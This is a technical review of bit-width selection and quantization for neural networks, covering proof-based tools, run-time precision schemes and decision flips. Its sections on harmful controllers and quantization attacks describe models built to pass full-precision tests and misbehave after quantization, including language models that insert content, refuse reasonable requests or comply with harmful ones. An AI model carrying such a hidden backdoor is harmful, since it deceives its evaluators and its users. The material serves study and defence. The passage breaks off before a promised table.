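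All the weighted sums in a layer share one format, so the number of unknowns depends on the number of layers, not the number of neurons. Whenever a solution existed, the solver found it within 0.15 seconds. The solver also had to be precise enough to account for rounding errors, which are around 10⁻⁹ at 32 bits. Two widely used commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, have tolerances of around 10⁻⁶, which is too coarse, so Lohar and colleagues used SCIP, with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵.

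### The unicycle controller

Their main example is a neural network controller for the unicycle model, a simple model of a car. The network takes the car's two position coordinates, speed and steering angle as inputs, and has 500 hidden neurons, two outputs and about 3,500 weights and biases. For a permitted error of 0.001, Aster took just under 50 seconds to assign widths of 18, 19, 20, 21, 24, 30 and 34 bits to different parts of the network.

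Lohar and colleagues compared it with Daisy, a sound precision tuner for general numerical programs. Daisy starts from the lowest uniform precision that meets the error bound. It then tries lowering the precision of groups of variables, repeating its error analysis of the whole program for each attempt. Daisy can't handle matrices or loops, so Lohar and colleagues had to write out every multiplication in the network separately. A single error analysis of the unicycle controller took almost 6 minutes, and the full search took more than 2.7 hours.

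They compiled the resulting code for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for any bit-width. An ordinary processor would gain little from a 19-bit number because it would normally store the number in 32 bits. On the FPGA, Aster's version took 27 machine cycles and Daisy's took 178, whether Daisy used uniform or mixed precision.

Cycle counts also depend on how the code is written. T S, Ghosh and Lohar used Aster to choose the formats in *Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems*, then compared several ways of writing the program. For the unicycle controller, Aster's code took 29 cycles with every operation written out and 864 with ordinary loops. Their version, with nested loops that the compiler could parallelize, took 18.

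### Results on other controllers

Lohar and colleagues tested 18 controllers with between 60 and 44,545 weights and biases. The table shows six of them, with a permitted error of 0.001 and Daisy in its mixed-precision mode.

| Controller | Weights and biases | Cycles, Daisy | Cycles, Aster | Search time, Daisy | Search time, Aster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 60 | 12 | 12 | 4 s | 2 s |
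| Acrobot | 375 | 24 | 25 | 197 s | 2 s |
| Single pendulum | 775 | 23 | 25 | 238 s | 4 s |
| Cruise control, 3 hidden layers | 980 | 49 | 44 | 292 s | 7 s |
| Drone | 3,457 | 62 | 48 | 2,033 s | 51 s |
| Unicycle | 3,500 | 178 | 27 | 9,981 s | 50 s |

Both tools produced working circuits for nine controllers. Aster's circuits were faster for five, equally fast for two, and slightly slower for the acrobot and the single pendulum. Daisy's uniform precision gave the fastest circuit for the single pendulum, at 22 cycles. Aster also found formats for six controllers on which Daisy ran out of time or found no solution. The largest of these took Aster 3.8 hours, and the compiler then failed to turn the code into a circuit within its five-hour limit.

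Each tool estimates the number of bits differently. By Daisy's estimate, Aster's circuits usually used more bits than Daisy's, and its drone controller used about 65% more, though it ran faster. Lohar and colleagues also found that Aster sometimes used more precision than it needed inside the weighted sums.

Aster failed at every setting on three controllers: two cruise controllers, with 7 and 10 hidden layers, and an aircraft collision-avoidance network. The interval analysis had produced ranges of around a billion. A number that large needs 31 integer bits, including the sign, so a 32-bit format would have only one bit left for the fraction. Narrowing the range of one input to the aircraft network from [−133, −129] to [−130, −129] let Aster find a solution in 16 seconds.

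To save time, Aster uses one range for all the inputs to a layer and another for all the layer's weights. Lohar and colleagues (2023) reported that they had not seen this significantly affect the results. But in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) needed fixed-point controllers with proofs and chose Daisy. They considered Aster unsuitable because its solver limited it to 32 bits and its imprecise ranges made deeper networks infeasible.

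### A separate format for every neuron

Benmaghnia, Martel and Seladji (2022), in *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis for Neural Networks*, choose precision more finely than Aster, giving each neuron its own format. The user sets an error threshold and a maximum width of 8, 16 or 32 bits, and linear programming finds the formats. This requires many more constraints, with 21,250 for a 150-neuron network that classifies breast tumours. Because of the solver's limits, the experiments used networks of at most 200 neurons.

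With 32-bit numbers and a threshold of about 0.01, the method reduced the storage for neuron values by 24–95% in six networks. The generated C code uses 32-bit integers, so only hardware with adjustable widths, such as an FPGA, would benefit from this reduction. With 16 bits, six of the seven networks could meet a threshold of 1/16, but none could meet the next threshold tested, 1/128.

The paper presents the threshold as guaranteed for every input in a range, but the argument has gaps. The neurons' ranges come from running the network on sample inputs, so another input could produce a larger value that overflows. The error formula also leaves out the product of two rounding errors, which is tiny but not zero.

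The linearization of the formula has a more serious problem. It bounds the exponent of a sum of errors by adding the exponents of the individual errors, which isn't valid. For example, four errors of 2⁻¹⁰ add up to 2⁻⁸, but adding their exponents gives −40. The method is therefore unsound, although the generated code may still meet the threshold in practice, as it did in the paper's tests.

### Preserving a classifier's decisions

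Aster bounds a numerical error, which suits a controller that outputs a steering angle. For a classifier, the engineer may care only that the class stays correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues built Quadapter for this purpose and describe it in *Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks*. Quadapter starts with a property that the original network satisfies, such as assigning the same class to every image within a small distance of a given one, and looks for bit-widths that preserve the property.

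Quadapter first works backward through the network. For each layer, it computes a set of values from which the remaining layers, still unquantized, are certain to give the right class. Because finding the whole set would take too long, it takes the region that the layer's values can reach and uses MILP to find how far it can enlarge that region before some value leads to a wrong class.

The tool then works forward through the layers. It quantizes the first layer with one fractional bit, then two, and so on up to 16, stopping when every value the layer can produce lies inside its safe set. It fixes that precision and moves to the next layer. If every layer passes, the property holds for the quantized network. If a layer fails at every precision, Quadapter returns "unknown".

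In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, Quadapter solved 1,801 of 2,000 tasks. The networks had one to three hidden layers of 100 or 512 neurons, and each task concerned one image and one distance. Quadapter failed most often on the networks with three hidden layers, where about 30% of tasks went unsolved because the safe sets were too small. For the MNIST network with three hidden layers, successful solutions averaged 11, 9, 6 and 3 bits from the first layer to the last. The early layers needed more bits because the safe sets shrink as the method works backward.

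Zhang and colleagues also tried letting a quarter of the neurons in each hidden layer leave their safe sets. This is still sound because the method checks the output layer in full. This version solved 1,874 tasks, and the average widths for the same MNIST network fell to 8, 5, 4 and 4 bits.

The proof covers only the region around one image, and the chosen bit-widths can make the network less accurate on other inputs. The average accuracy of the Fashion-MNIST network with three hidden layers fell from 87.2% to 74.2% with the strict version, and to 85.7% with the relaxed one. A deployed classifier also needs one set of bit-widths for all its inputs, whereas each robustness task produced a separate set.

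Quadapter can choose shared bit-widths for another property, the absence of a *backdoor*, a pattern that, when added to an image, makes a classifier output an attacker's chosen class. It tests random groups of images and gives statistical evidence, not certainty, that no such pattern of a given size and position works on at least 90% of images. For 3-by-3-pixel patterns, the first layer needed 12 to 15 bits on average.

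Quadapter quantizes only the weights and biases, so activations stay in floating point and the proof doesn't cover their rounding errors. It guarantees that the quantized network has the chosen property, but not that it agrees with the original network on every input. *ARQ* (2024) similarly aims to choose mixed precision for classifiers while preserving their certified robustness.

### The price of covering the worst case

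A static proof requires every input to use as many bits as the worst case needs. The unicycle controller's first input coordinate ranges from −0.6 to 9.55, so its format has 5 integer bits, including the sign. If the car spent nearly all its time with that coordinate below 1, the chip would still store and process all 5 bits.

The proven error bound is also usually larger than any error that can occur. Each extra fractional bit halves the rounding step, so a bound that is 8 times too high requires about 3 extra bits per value. In the earlier example, where the error bound grows fivefold in each of five layers, offsetting that growth would take about 12 extra bits. Similarly, for four of its larger controllers, Aster could not prove an output error of at most 0.001 at any precision it considered when the inputs had an initial error of about one millionth. It could when the input error was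 much smaller.

Teuber and colleagues show how many bits such a proof can require. One of their networks, a cruise controller with 256 neurons and more than 12,000 weights and biases, had a permitted error of 1.0 in its acceleration output. Daisy still needed 32 bits to prove that the error stayed within this limit. Mixed precision lowered some variables to 31 bits, which saved 3.66% of the total bits but no running time. A second cruise controller needed 29 to 32 bits, and two aircraft collision-avoidance networks needed about 42. Mixed precision saved 2% to 6% of the bits in these three networks. The gain was much larger for a robot controller defined by a short formula. With a permitted error of 0.25, its widths fell from 32 bits to at most 17 and its running time from 68 cycles to 30.

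Networks without such proofs can use far fewer bits. Kresse and Lampert (2026), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, trained controllers for five simulated robot tasks with rounding built into the training. Controllers with as few as 2 or 3 bits per weight were competitive with full-precision ones. The proof requirement doesn't explain the whole gap between 3 bits and 32, because the tasks and networks also differ. Kresse and Lampert also measured task performance rather than closeness to a reference network, and a controller can perform well while producing quite different outputs from the reference.

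Better analysis could reduce the precision that a proof requires. Debbas and colleagues computed tighter bounds than QEBVerif for small input regions, and a similar improvement in a tool like Aster would save roughly two or three fractional bits per value. Another option is to change the network so that its worst case is less severe. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) does this by keeping a network's internal state within a stable region, away from values that could overflow.

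*Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* uses a probabilistic bound instead of a worst-case one to choose each layer's bit-width. The choice depends on how much the layer amplifies errors on actual data, so the method doesn't use extra bits to cover inputs that almost never occur.

Precision can also vary over time. *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) schedules when a controller uses 16-bit or 32-bit floating point, and its optimisation includes sound bounds on the rounding error. The switching controllers ran 26.5% faster on average than 32-bit ones, and their control was nearly optimal. In one example, a controller running entirely in 16 bits accumulated so much error that the measure of control performance was no longer a valid number.

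### Networks still out of reach

Aster handles only fully connected networks with ReLU or linear activations. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid would first need a piecewise linear approximation, and the bound would have to include the error from that approximation. Lohar and colleagues expect the method to extend to the sparse matrices in convolutional networks, the usual design for images, but T S and colleagues still list those as future work. Depth is a problem even for supported networks, such as the cruise controllers with 7 and 10 hidden layers.

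Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, pose a harder problem than their size, because their attention layers multiply activations by other activations. In Aster's constraints, one factor in every product is a weight, which is a known constant, so Aster can compute in advance how much an incoming error grows. When two activations are multiplied, both carry errors and vary with the input, and how much one error grows depends on the size of the other activation.

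## What do run-time precision schemes gain and risk?

Setting bit-widths by a static proof gives every input as many bits as the worst one needs. Run-time schemes avoid this by fitting the scales (dynamic quantization) or the bit-widths (adaptive precision) to the current input. Some of the gains are large, but nearly all the evidence for them is average performance on test data.

### One outlier makes a whole layer coarser

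A dynamic quantizer that sets its scale from the largest absolute value is sensitive to outliers. With signed 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, a largest value of 1 gives a step of 1/127, or about 0.008. If a single activation reaches 50, the step becomes 50/127, or about 0.39, for every activation that shares the scale.

Suppose the other activations are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60. The fine step rounds them to 0.150, 0.299 and 0.598, while the coarse step rounds them to 0, 0.39 and 0.79. The coarse step leaves only seven levels for all values between −1 and 1, fewer than a 3-bit quantizer fitted to that range would have.

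No value is clipped, but the largest rounding error, half a step, rises from 0.004 to 0.2. A static scale fitted to the range from −1 to 1 would clip the outlier from 50 to 1 but keep the small values precise. Which scale does less damage depends on how the next layer uses the outlier.

A shared scale also links otherwise unrelated activations. If the largest activation rises from 50 to 52, the step rises from 0.394 to 0.409. An unchanged activation of 0.2 then rounds to 0 instead of 0.394, because it has gone from just over half a step to just under.

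Engineers can limit an outlier's effect by giving each channel or small block of values its own scale. NVFP4, a 4-bit format for NVIDIA's chips, has one scale for every 16 values, so an outlier affects only the 15 other values in its block.

### What dynamic scales gain

*A probabilistic framework for dynamic quantization* (Santini, Paissan and Farella, 2025) compared static and dynamic scales at 8 bits. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corrupted images had noise, blur, colour shifts and similar defects.

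| | Normal images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 80.9% | 49.6% |
| Dynamic, one scale per channel | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Dynamic, one scale per layer | 79.2% | 48.3% |
| Static, one scale per layer | 78.0% | 45.8% |
| Static, one scale per channel | 71.2% | 38.8% |

Giving each channel its own scale improved dynamic quantization but hurt static quantization. Santini and colleagues suggest that a badly calibrated range for a single channel almost always hurts accuracy, whereas sharing a range across channels can mask the error. They calibrated the static scales on only 16 images, so a larger sample might have narrowed the gap. Dynamic scales gave the best results in most of their other tests too, but static scales did slightly better at outlining objects in corrupted images.

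The main drawback is higher memory use. A static quantizer can convert each output to 8 bits as soon as the chip has computed it. A dynamic quantizer has to keep all of a layer's outputs at high precision until it has computed their range. Storing 100,000 outputs takes 400 kilobytes at 32 bits, compared with 100 kilobytes at 8 bits, and that can be too much for a microcontroller.

To save this memory, Santini and colleagues predict a layer's output range before computing the layer. They treat the weights as independent draws from a bell curve. The expected output is the average weight times the sum of the inputs, and its variance is the variance of the weights times the sum of the squared inputs. The range extends a fixed number of standard deviations on either side of the expected output. On normal images, accuracy usually fell between that of static and dynamic scales. But the weights of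 a trained network aren't independent draws, so an output can fall outside the predicted range and be clipped. Ordinary dynamic scales prevent this clipping.

### How a controller chooses bit-widths

In *Arbitrary Bit-width Network*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained one network to work at many combinations of bit-widths, and a second, very small network to choose the bit-width for each layer. On ImageNet, the system was 1.1 percentage points more accurate than an existing method with one fixed combination, and used 36.2% less computation.

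Changing the bit-width at run time itself takes computation. Earlier systems converted each integer to floating point and then back to an integer of the new width. Shalby, Pittorino and colleagues (2025), in *DQT*, estimate that this takes 20 to 55 processor cycles per value. Their system changes the width in about one cycle by dropping bits from the end of the integer.

For example, the 8-bit integer 188 is 10111100 in binary. Dropping the last four bits leaves 1011, or 11. Each 4-bit step is worth 16 of the old steps, so 11 stands for 176. The nearest 4-bit value is 12, which stands for 192. Dropping bits always rounds down, so the error can approach a whole step, unless the chip performs one more operation to round to the nearest value, which limits the error to half a step.

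For each input, DQT works as follows:

1. The controller, a network with two small layers, gives a score to every candidate bit-width in every layer.
2. In each layer, the system picks the width with the highest score.
3. It shortens the stored 8-bit weights and the incoming activations to that width.
4. It computes the layer in integer arithmetic and passes the result on.

Shalby and colleagues train the controller and the main network together. The controller picks the option with the highest score, an abrupt choice that training can't adjust gradually, so they replace it with a smooth approximation during training. They also train the network to perform well when every layer uses the same bit width. Without this, the 2-bit version trained poorly, because the controller rarely chose 2 bits and the network was therefore seldom trained with them.

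On ImageNet, a ResNet50 that averaged about 4 bits reached 77.00% accuracy, compared with 76.70% for the best static 4-bit network tested and 76.94% for the best earlier adaptive one. Shalby and colleagues describe their network as needing less computation than a fixed 4-bit one, but by their own figures it needs slightly more (61.39 billion bit operations against 61.27 billion). At about 5 bits, the advantage over the best static network was 0.55 points. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network, it was between 0.4 and 1.1 points. The gains are modest, and the comparison counts operations instead of measuring running time.

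The network also has to store 8-bit weights so that it can shorten them at run time, and these take twice as much memory as the weights of a static 4-bit network.

### Run-time precision in language models

Several systems from 2026 apply these ideas to language models, with larger reported gains. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the whole prompt (prefill), and arithmetic takes most of the time. It then generates its answer one token at a time (decoding). The chip has to load all the weights from memory again for each token, so loading fewer bits makes decoding faster.

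*GRINQH* (Oberländer, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) sets the precision of each weight based on the size of the activation it is about to multiply. A weight error of 0.1 changes the sum by 0.5 if the activation is 5, but by only 0.002 if the activation is 0.02. The system therefore loads up to 8 bits for weights that multiply large activations, loads fewer bits for the others, and skips the weights that multiply the smallest activations. The thresholds between these groups come from calibration data and don't change afterward.

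Oberländer and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It solved 85.1% at full precision and 81.5% at an average of 2.98 bits, while the best static 3-bit method in the comparison solved 68.5%. Compared with an optimized static 4-bit program, decoding was 28% faster at 2 bits and 14% faster at 3 bits, but 2% slower at 4 bits. Prefill was about 20% slower at all three settings. The system, designed for a single user at a time, reduces memory traffic but not storage, because all 8 bits must be available.

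*MoBiQuant* (2026) presents a system that varies precision from token to token. It splits each weight into four 2-bit slices, and a small trained network, called a router, sets how many slices each token uses. Choosing the right number is hard because the tokens with the largest errors at 3 bits are often not the ones with the largest errors at 4. Extra precision can also make the model perform worse. In one experiment with a model calibrated for 3 bits, running every token at 4 bits gave worse results than keeping the 10% of tokens with the largest 3-bit errors at 3 bits and running the rest at 4.

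This system generated text 34% and 23% faster on average than two other methods that can switch precision, but it did not always beat static methods on accuracy. Accuracy is usually measured by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the system's perplexity was 7.97 at an average of 3 bits, compared with 8.14 for the best static method. At 4 bits, it was 7.31, compared with 6.40 for the best static method.

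*AutoEMatic* (Ramachandran, Elangovan and colleagues, 2026) uses written rules instead of a trained controller to choose 2, 4 or 6 bits for a layer. The rules consider how uncertain the model was about the previous token and how much each layer changes the data passing through it. The next layer gets more bits if several layers in a row make large changes, and fewer if they make small ones.

On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.6% at full precision, 71.7% with AutoEMatic, 62.0% with a static mixture of 4 and 6 bits, and 50.0% with every layer at 4 bits. AutoEMatic generated output at 90–98% of the speed of the uniform 4-bit version, so its benefit here is accuracy rather than speed. Ramachandran and colleagues also simulated a chip designed for their number format. It ran 1.6 to 2.3 times as fast as a 4-bit chip at the same accuracy and used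 7–23% less energy.

The rules were checked against the lowest precision at which each layer would leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. Calculating this precision needs the full-precision model, so it can't be done in a deployed system. The rules gave a layer too few bits in 7.7% of cases, compared with 26.9% and 37.6% for two methods that set their precision in advance. The comparison somewhat favours AutoEMatic, because the benchmark for its rules never required more than 6 bits, while the benchmark for the other two could require 8. Even with that advantage, 7.7% is a high rate for anything that needs a guarantee.

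### Does adapting to new data help?

The best argument for run-time schemes is that the data a system processes in use can differ from the data its engineers had. Geens, Debelle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Kameleo* by calibrating an existing method on each of seven text collections, including novels, program code and German Wikipedia, and then running each setting on the other six. The method was allowed to raise perplexity by 1%. It stayed within that limit on the data used to calibrate it, but exceeded it in 18 of the 42 transfers, by as much as 2.9%.

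Their own design is a chip that sets the precision of its activations itself. For each matrix multiplication, it compares the results at several lower precisions with the result at full precision. The chip processes numbers one bit at a time, so it produces the low-precision results while computing the full-precision one, and they add almost no overhead. It sets the precision after two passes over the first tokens of a job and keeps it for the rest of the job. This kept perplexity within the limit on all seven collections.

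However, so did a static setting that used the longest format any of the seven had needed. It was slightly faster, cutting arithmetic by a factor of 2.39 instead of about 2.27. Choosing the format at run time was useful only for data that nobody could calibrate on in advance.

Kameleo's test is also much weaker than an error bound. It accepts a precision if no more than 28% of a multiplication's outputs change by more than one sixteenth, and it doesn't limit how much those outputs change. Later tokens in the same job can differ from the ones it measured. The 1% limit applies to average perplexity over a text, so a few very bad predictions could go unnoticed.

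### What the tests leave unproved

Nobody has shown that any of these controllers gives every input enough bits. A learned controller is itself a neural network trained to do well on average, so it can give an unfamiliar input too few bits. Written rules are easier to inspect, but AutoEMatic's rules rest on patterns its designers observed in particular models.

A controller's choices also change abruptly. Suppose it scores 4 bits at 1.02 and 8 bits at 1.01 for one layer, so it picks 4. A slightly brighter image could reverse that order and make it pick 8. If the layer's activations range from 0 to 10, the quantization step would drop from 0.67 to 0.04. A static quantized network also jumps when a value crosses a rounding threshold, but each crossing moves only that value, by one step. Switching bit-width changes the rounding for the whole layer. Two nearly identical inputs can therefore pass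 through effectively different networks, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

Ramachandran and colleagues tried a policy that reacted to every rise and fall in their signals, and it dropped to 2 bits at layers that needed 6. Waiting for several layers to agree made such mistakes less common, but the choice still changes at a threshold.

There are also far too many possible bit-width assignments to test. With eight bit-widths available in each of 20 layers, there are 8²⁰ assignments, or about 1.2 quintillion. Requiring the widths to add up to 110 bits would still leave about 7 quadrillion. A test set of 3,600 images can exercise at most 3,600 of them, one per image. Training also covers only a tiny fraction. Tang and colleagues could train on only a sample of the roughly 3 × 10²⁰ combinations in a network with 34 layers and four possible widths per layer.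 A proof could bound all the assignments at once, but none of these systems comes with one.

DQT also introduces error by rounding the factors that convert one scale to another, which it does to avoid floating point. If the correct factor is 1.4, DQT uses 1, and 200 stays at 200 when it should become 280. Shalby and colleagues include this arithmetic in training so that training can adjust the weights to compensate. This evidently works well on average, since accuracy stays high, but it doesn't bound the error in the logits.

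### Networks trained to fail

The experiments so far measure how well run-time precision works when everyone involved wants it to work. Frank and Ardis asked how badly it could go wrong. They deliberately trained networks and controllers to fail together, using a collection of pet photographs in 37 breeds, with about 3,600 images for training and 3,600 for testing. Their procedure was as follows:

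1. Train a large classifier and treat it as a black box, which answers queries but keeps its weights hidden. This imitates a model bought from an outside supplier.
2. Train a smaller network to imitate its answers.
3. Make two copies of the smaller network, one to be robust and one to be harmful. Give each copy its own controller, a small network that looks at the image and scores every bit-width for every layer.
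4. Train each copy together with its controller. Reward the robust pair when quantization leaves the class unchanged, and the harmful pair when it changes the class.
5. At the same time, train both copies to keep giving the original answers at full precision.

To prevent the harmful controller from succeeding simply by choosing very few bits, Frank and Ardis gave both controllers the same fixed bit budget. They treated the choice as a knapsack problem, in which each bit-width has a value, the controller's score, and a size, its number of bits. An algorithm picks one width per layer to maximize the total score while using exactly the budgeted number of bits. Both controllers therefore use the same number of bits on every image and can differ only in how they distribute them across layers.

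The weights stayed at 16 bits. The activations had dynamic scales, set by their smallest and largest values, so the study combines both kinds of run-time adjustment.

The clearest result came from ResNet18, which had 20 adjustable layers in this setup. The controllers could assign each layer between 4 and 10 bits, with a total of 130 bits, or 6.5 per layer on average. At full precision, the robust network classified 88.17% of the test images correctly and the harmful one 88.09%, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed a meaningful difference. Quantization lowered the robust network's accuracy by 0.22 percentage points and the harmful network's by 24.39.

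Frank and Ardis then swapped the controllers and tried random bit-widths with the same budget. They also included the ordinary network that both copies came from, which scored 88.03% at full precision.

| Bit-widths chosen by | Ordinary network | Robust network | Harmful network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust controller | 87.92% | 87.95% | 87.08% |
| Harmful controller | 87.68% | 87.71% | 63.70% |
| Chance | 87.79% | 88.06% | 82.50% |

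The harmful controller lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only about a third of a point, and the harmful network lost only about one point with the robust controller. The severe failure required both a network with hidden weak points and a controller that had learned where they were. Random bit-widths lowered the harmful network's accuracy by more than 5 points, so a test with random assignments would have given some warning.

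The weak points were in the later layers. In layers 15 and 17, quantization raised the share of activations at or near zero by 15–20%. Frank and Ardis suggest that these layers have many small activations and a few very large ones, which is the outlier problem again. A scale that ignores the most extreme values might help, although it would clip them. The location of the weak points varies between designs, and in MobileNetV4, a network for phones, the problems began in the early layers.

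Even with deliberate training, it was hard to produce a network that looked normal at full precision but failed when quantized. Frank and Ardis trained 27 harmful pairs, using three network designs with different budgets and bit-width options. In 22 of them, quantization lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. But most of these networks had already become noticeably less accurate at full precision, so a buyer could have seen the problem. Only five stayed within one point of their original accuracy at full precision, and those lost between 12 and 26 points when quantized.

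The study shows that such failures are possible, but it can't show how often they happen, because every failing pair had been trained to fail. The ordinary network did well with all three sources of bit-widths. Frank and Ardis suggest that unusual inputs might cause similar failures without such training, but they leave this to later work.

### Attacks that use quantization

An attacker can also make a run-time scheme use more energy or time. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of such attacks, describes a kind of dynamic quantization that finds outliers in each input and processes them at higher precision than the rest. *QuantAttack* (2023) describes altering images so that such a network performs more high-precision operations. The attacker also tries to keep the predicted class the same, which makes the attack harder to notice.

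A guarantee about decisions offers no protection here, because the decisions stay the same while the battery drains or the answer arrives late. The energy and time used can't exceed what running every operation at the highest precision would take, but an engineer who has to plan for that maximum can't count on the savings. A fixed budget like the one in Frank and Ardis's study removes this weakness because every input uses the same total number of bits, but it also prevents a hard input from getting more bits than an easy one.

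In another attack, someone tampers with the model before it is quantized. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes models that appear harmless at full precision and misbehave only after quantization, so testing the full-precision version does not reveal the problem. According to *ReQOR* (2026), a language model attacked this way can insert content of the attacker's choice, refuse reasonable requests, or comply with harmful requests that the full-precision version refuses.

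Static quantization with fixed scales can also trigger this behaviour, because the attacker targets widely used quantization formats and doesn't need to control how the victim runs the model.

A tight bound on the error from quantization would rule out this kind of attack on the inputs it covers, because a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantization must have substantially different outputs for the same input. Current methods can't compute such bounds for language models. The defence in *ReQOR* also compares the two versions of the model, but without proving a bound. It uses the full-precision model, which still behaves normally, as a reference for repairing the quantized one.

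## How can the risk near a decision boundary be bounded?

Even with a sound error bound, the margin test cannot rule out that quantization changes the predicted class of inputs near a decision boundary. Engineers can measure how often these inputs change class, estimate how close each one is to changing, or look for a tighter proof.

### Where flips occur

Most flips happen at small margins. Kiselev sorted CIFAR-10 test images by the reference network's margin and compared the lowest 20% with the full set. With 6-bit weights, 24.5% of decisions flipped in the low-margin group, compared with 5.3% overall. Since that group holds a fifth of the images, it accounts for about 4.9 of the 5.3 percentage points. The decision flipped for only about one in 200 of the other images.

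A large margin protects less at lower precision. Kiselev also tested a smaller network on part of CIFAR-10. The last column of the table follows from the other two flip rates.

| Bits per weight | Flips, all images | Flips, lowest 20% by margin | Flips, other 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.4% | 16.9% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 39.8% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 53.5% | 19.4% |

At 6 bits, nearly every flip was in the low-margin group. At 3 bits, the errors were large enough to flip almost a fifth of the images outside that group. Neither network was a strong classifier (the larger one got 70% of images right at full precision), so a more accurate network might have fewer images near a boundary and fewer flips.

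### A stopping rule based on the boundary

Kiselev uses measurements of the boundary to decide how far to lower the precision:

1. Quantize the network at several bit-widths.
2. On calibration images, measure the loss of accuracy, the flip rate, and estimates of how far the boundary has moved and turned.
3. Compare the two networks' boundaries on a few two-dimensional slices of the input space.
4. Choose the smallest bit-width that meets a preset limit on every measurement. If none does, report the one that comes closest and let the engineer decide.

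The table compares this rule with one that limits only the accuracy loss and the flip rate. "Digits" is a collection of very small images of handwritten numbers.

| Data | Bits, simpler rule | Bits, boundary rule | Flips, simpler rule | Flips, boundary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 8 | 0.94% | 0.22% |
| MNIST | 3 | 4 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 5 | 6.8% | 1.7% |

The boundary rule reduced flips by using more bits. A stricter limit on the flip rate alone might have led to the same bit-widths, so these results don't show that the boundary measurements are necessary. When Kiselev also quantized the activations on CIFAR-10, every bit-width broke at least one of the limits.

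The slices are the weakest part of the method. A slice is a plane through the input space, divided into a grid. A grid cell is on a network's boundary if the network assigns its corners to different classes. The score is the number of cells on only one network's boundary divided by the number on at least one network's boundary. A score of 0 means the two networks have identical boundary cells, and 1 means they have none in common.

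On CIFAR-10, Kiselev used three slices of 16 × 16 points each, or 768 points in a 3,072-dimensional space. A boundary could move a long way without crossing any of them. Most points on a slice also look nothing like real images.

The score also depends on the grid, because a boundary that runs along the edge of a row of cells can move into the next row after a tiny shift. On one slice of the digits data, the score was 0.43 even though 8-bit quantization changed the class of only 0.56% of the grid points and of no test images. Scores on calibration data predicted scores on new data well, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10, so the slices are useful for comparing candidate networks, but they don't bound the number of flips.

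### Flips in language models

Quantization also changes language models' answers, and their margins help explain why accuracy barely reflects these changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared 16-bit models with quantized versions on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. These figures exclude switches from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the figures for multiple-choice questions by another 20–40%.

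Accuracy holds up well under quantization partly because models tend to have smaller margins on questions they get wrong, so their wrong answers change more easily than their right ones. Otherwise, random errors would tend to lower accuracy, since a question with four options has three wrong answers. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the average gap between the two most probable answers was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Typically more than a third of the changed wrong answers became right, so gains and losses roughly cancelled.

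In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) studied token choice in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. Each copy predicted the next token from the same preceding text as its original, so an early flip couldn't cause later ones.

The flip rate was close to the *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the tokens' probabilities, averaged over the text. The median ratio between the two was 1.05, and 95% of the ratios were between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.03 therefore suggests that about 3% of the tokens change. Simple rounding to two-bit weights changed 94–100% of the tokens.

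For small errors, Almeida Felicio derives an approximate formula:

flip rate ≈ ½ × (density of margins near zero) × (average change in the gap)

Here the gap is the difference between the log-probabilities of the top two tokens. Suppose 1% of tokens have a gap below 0.1, which is a density of 0.1 per unit, and quantization changes the gap by 0.2 on average. The formula then gives a flip rate of ½ × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%. It includes the factor of ½ because about half of the changes widen the gap. In each text collection, the measured flip rate was within about 10% of the prediction.

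Almeida Felicio also proves an upper limit. For a token to flip, the old winner must lose probability and the new one must gain it, and together these changes must cover the margin between them. Neither change can exceed the total variation at that token, so a flip requires a total variation of at least half the margin. It follows that, for any threshold h,

flip rate ≤ (share of tokens with a margin below h) + 2 × (average total variation) / h

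If 5% of tokens have a margin below 0.2 and the average total variation is 0.02, at most 5% + 20% = 25% can flip. The observed pattern suggests that about 2% would flip. Measured flip rates were typically 16% of the proven limit, so the limit is safe but loose. The limit applies only to the text used to measure the total variation.

Some flips are not caused by quantization. With 16-bit logits, a median of about 1.2% of tokens had an exact tie for first place, so even the original model's choice was arbitrary for those tokens. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only flips beyond those caused by changing the software engine, restarting it or regrouping the inputs.

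### Advice that stops working

Some uses of a model produce inputs near the boundary by design. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the bank may tell the applicant what to change to get approved. This advice, called *algorithmic recourse*, is usually to make the easiest change that works. That change tends to put the applicant just across the boundary, where quantization can easily reverse the decision.

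Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *When Bits Break Recourse*, produced advice with full-precision models and checked whether it still worked after quantization. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 percentage points. The table shows how much of the advice failed.

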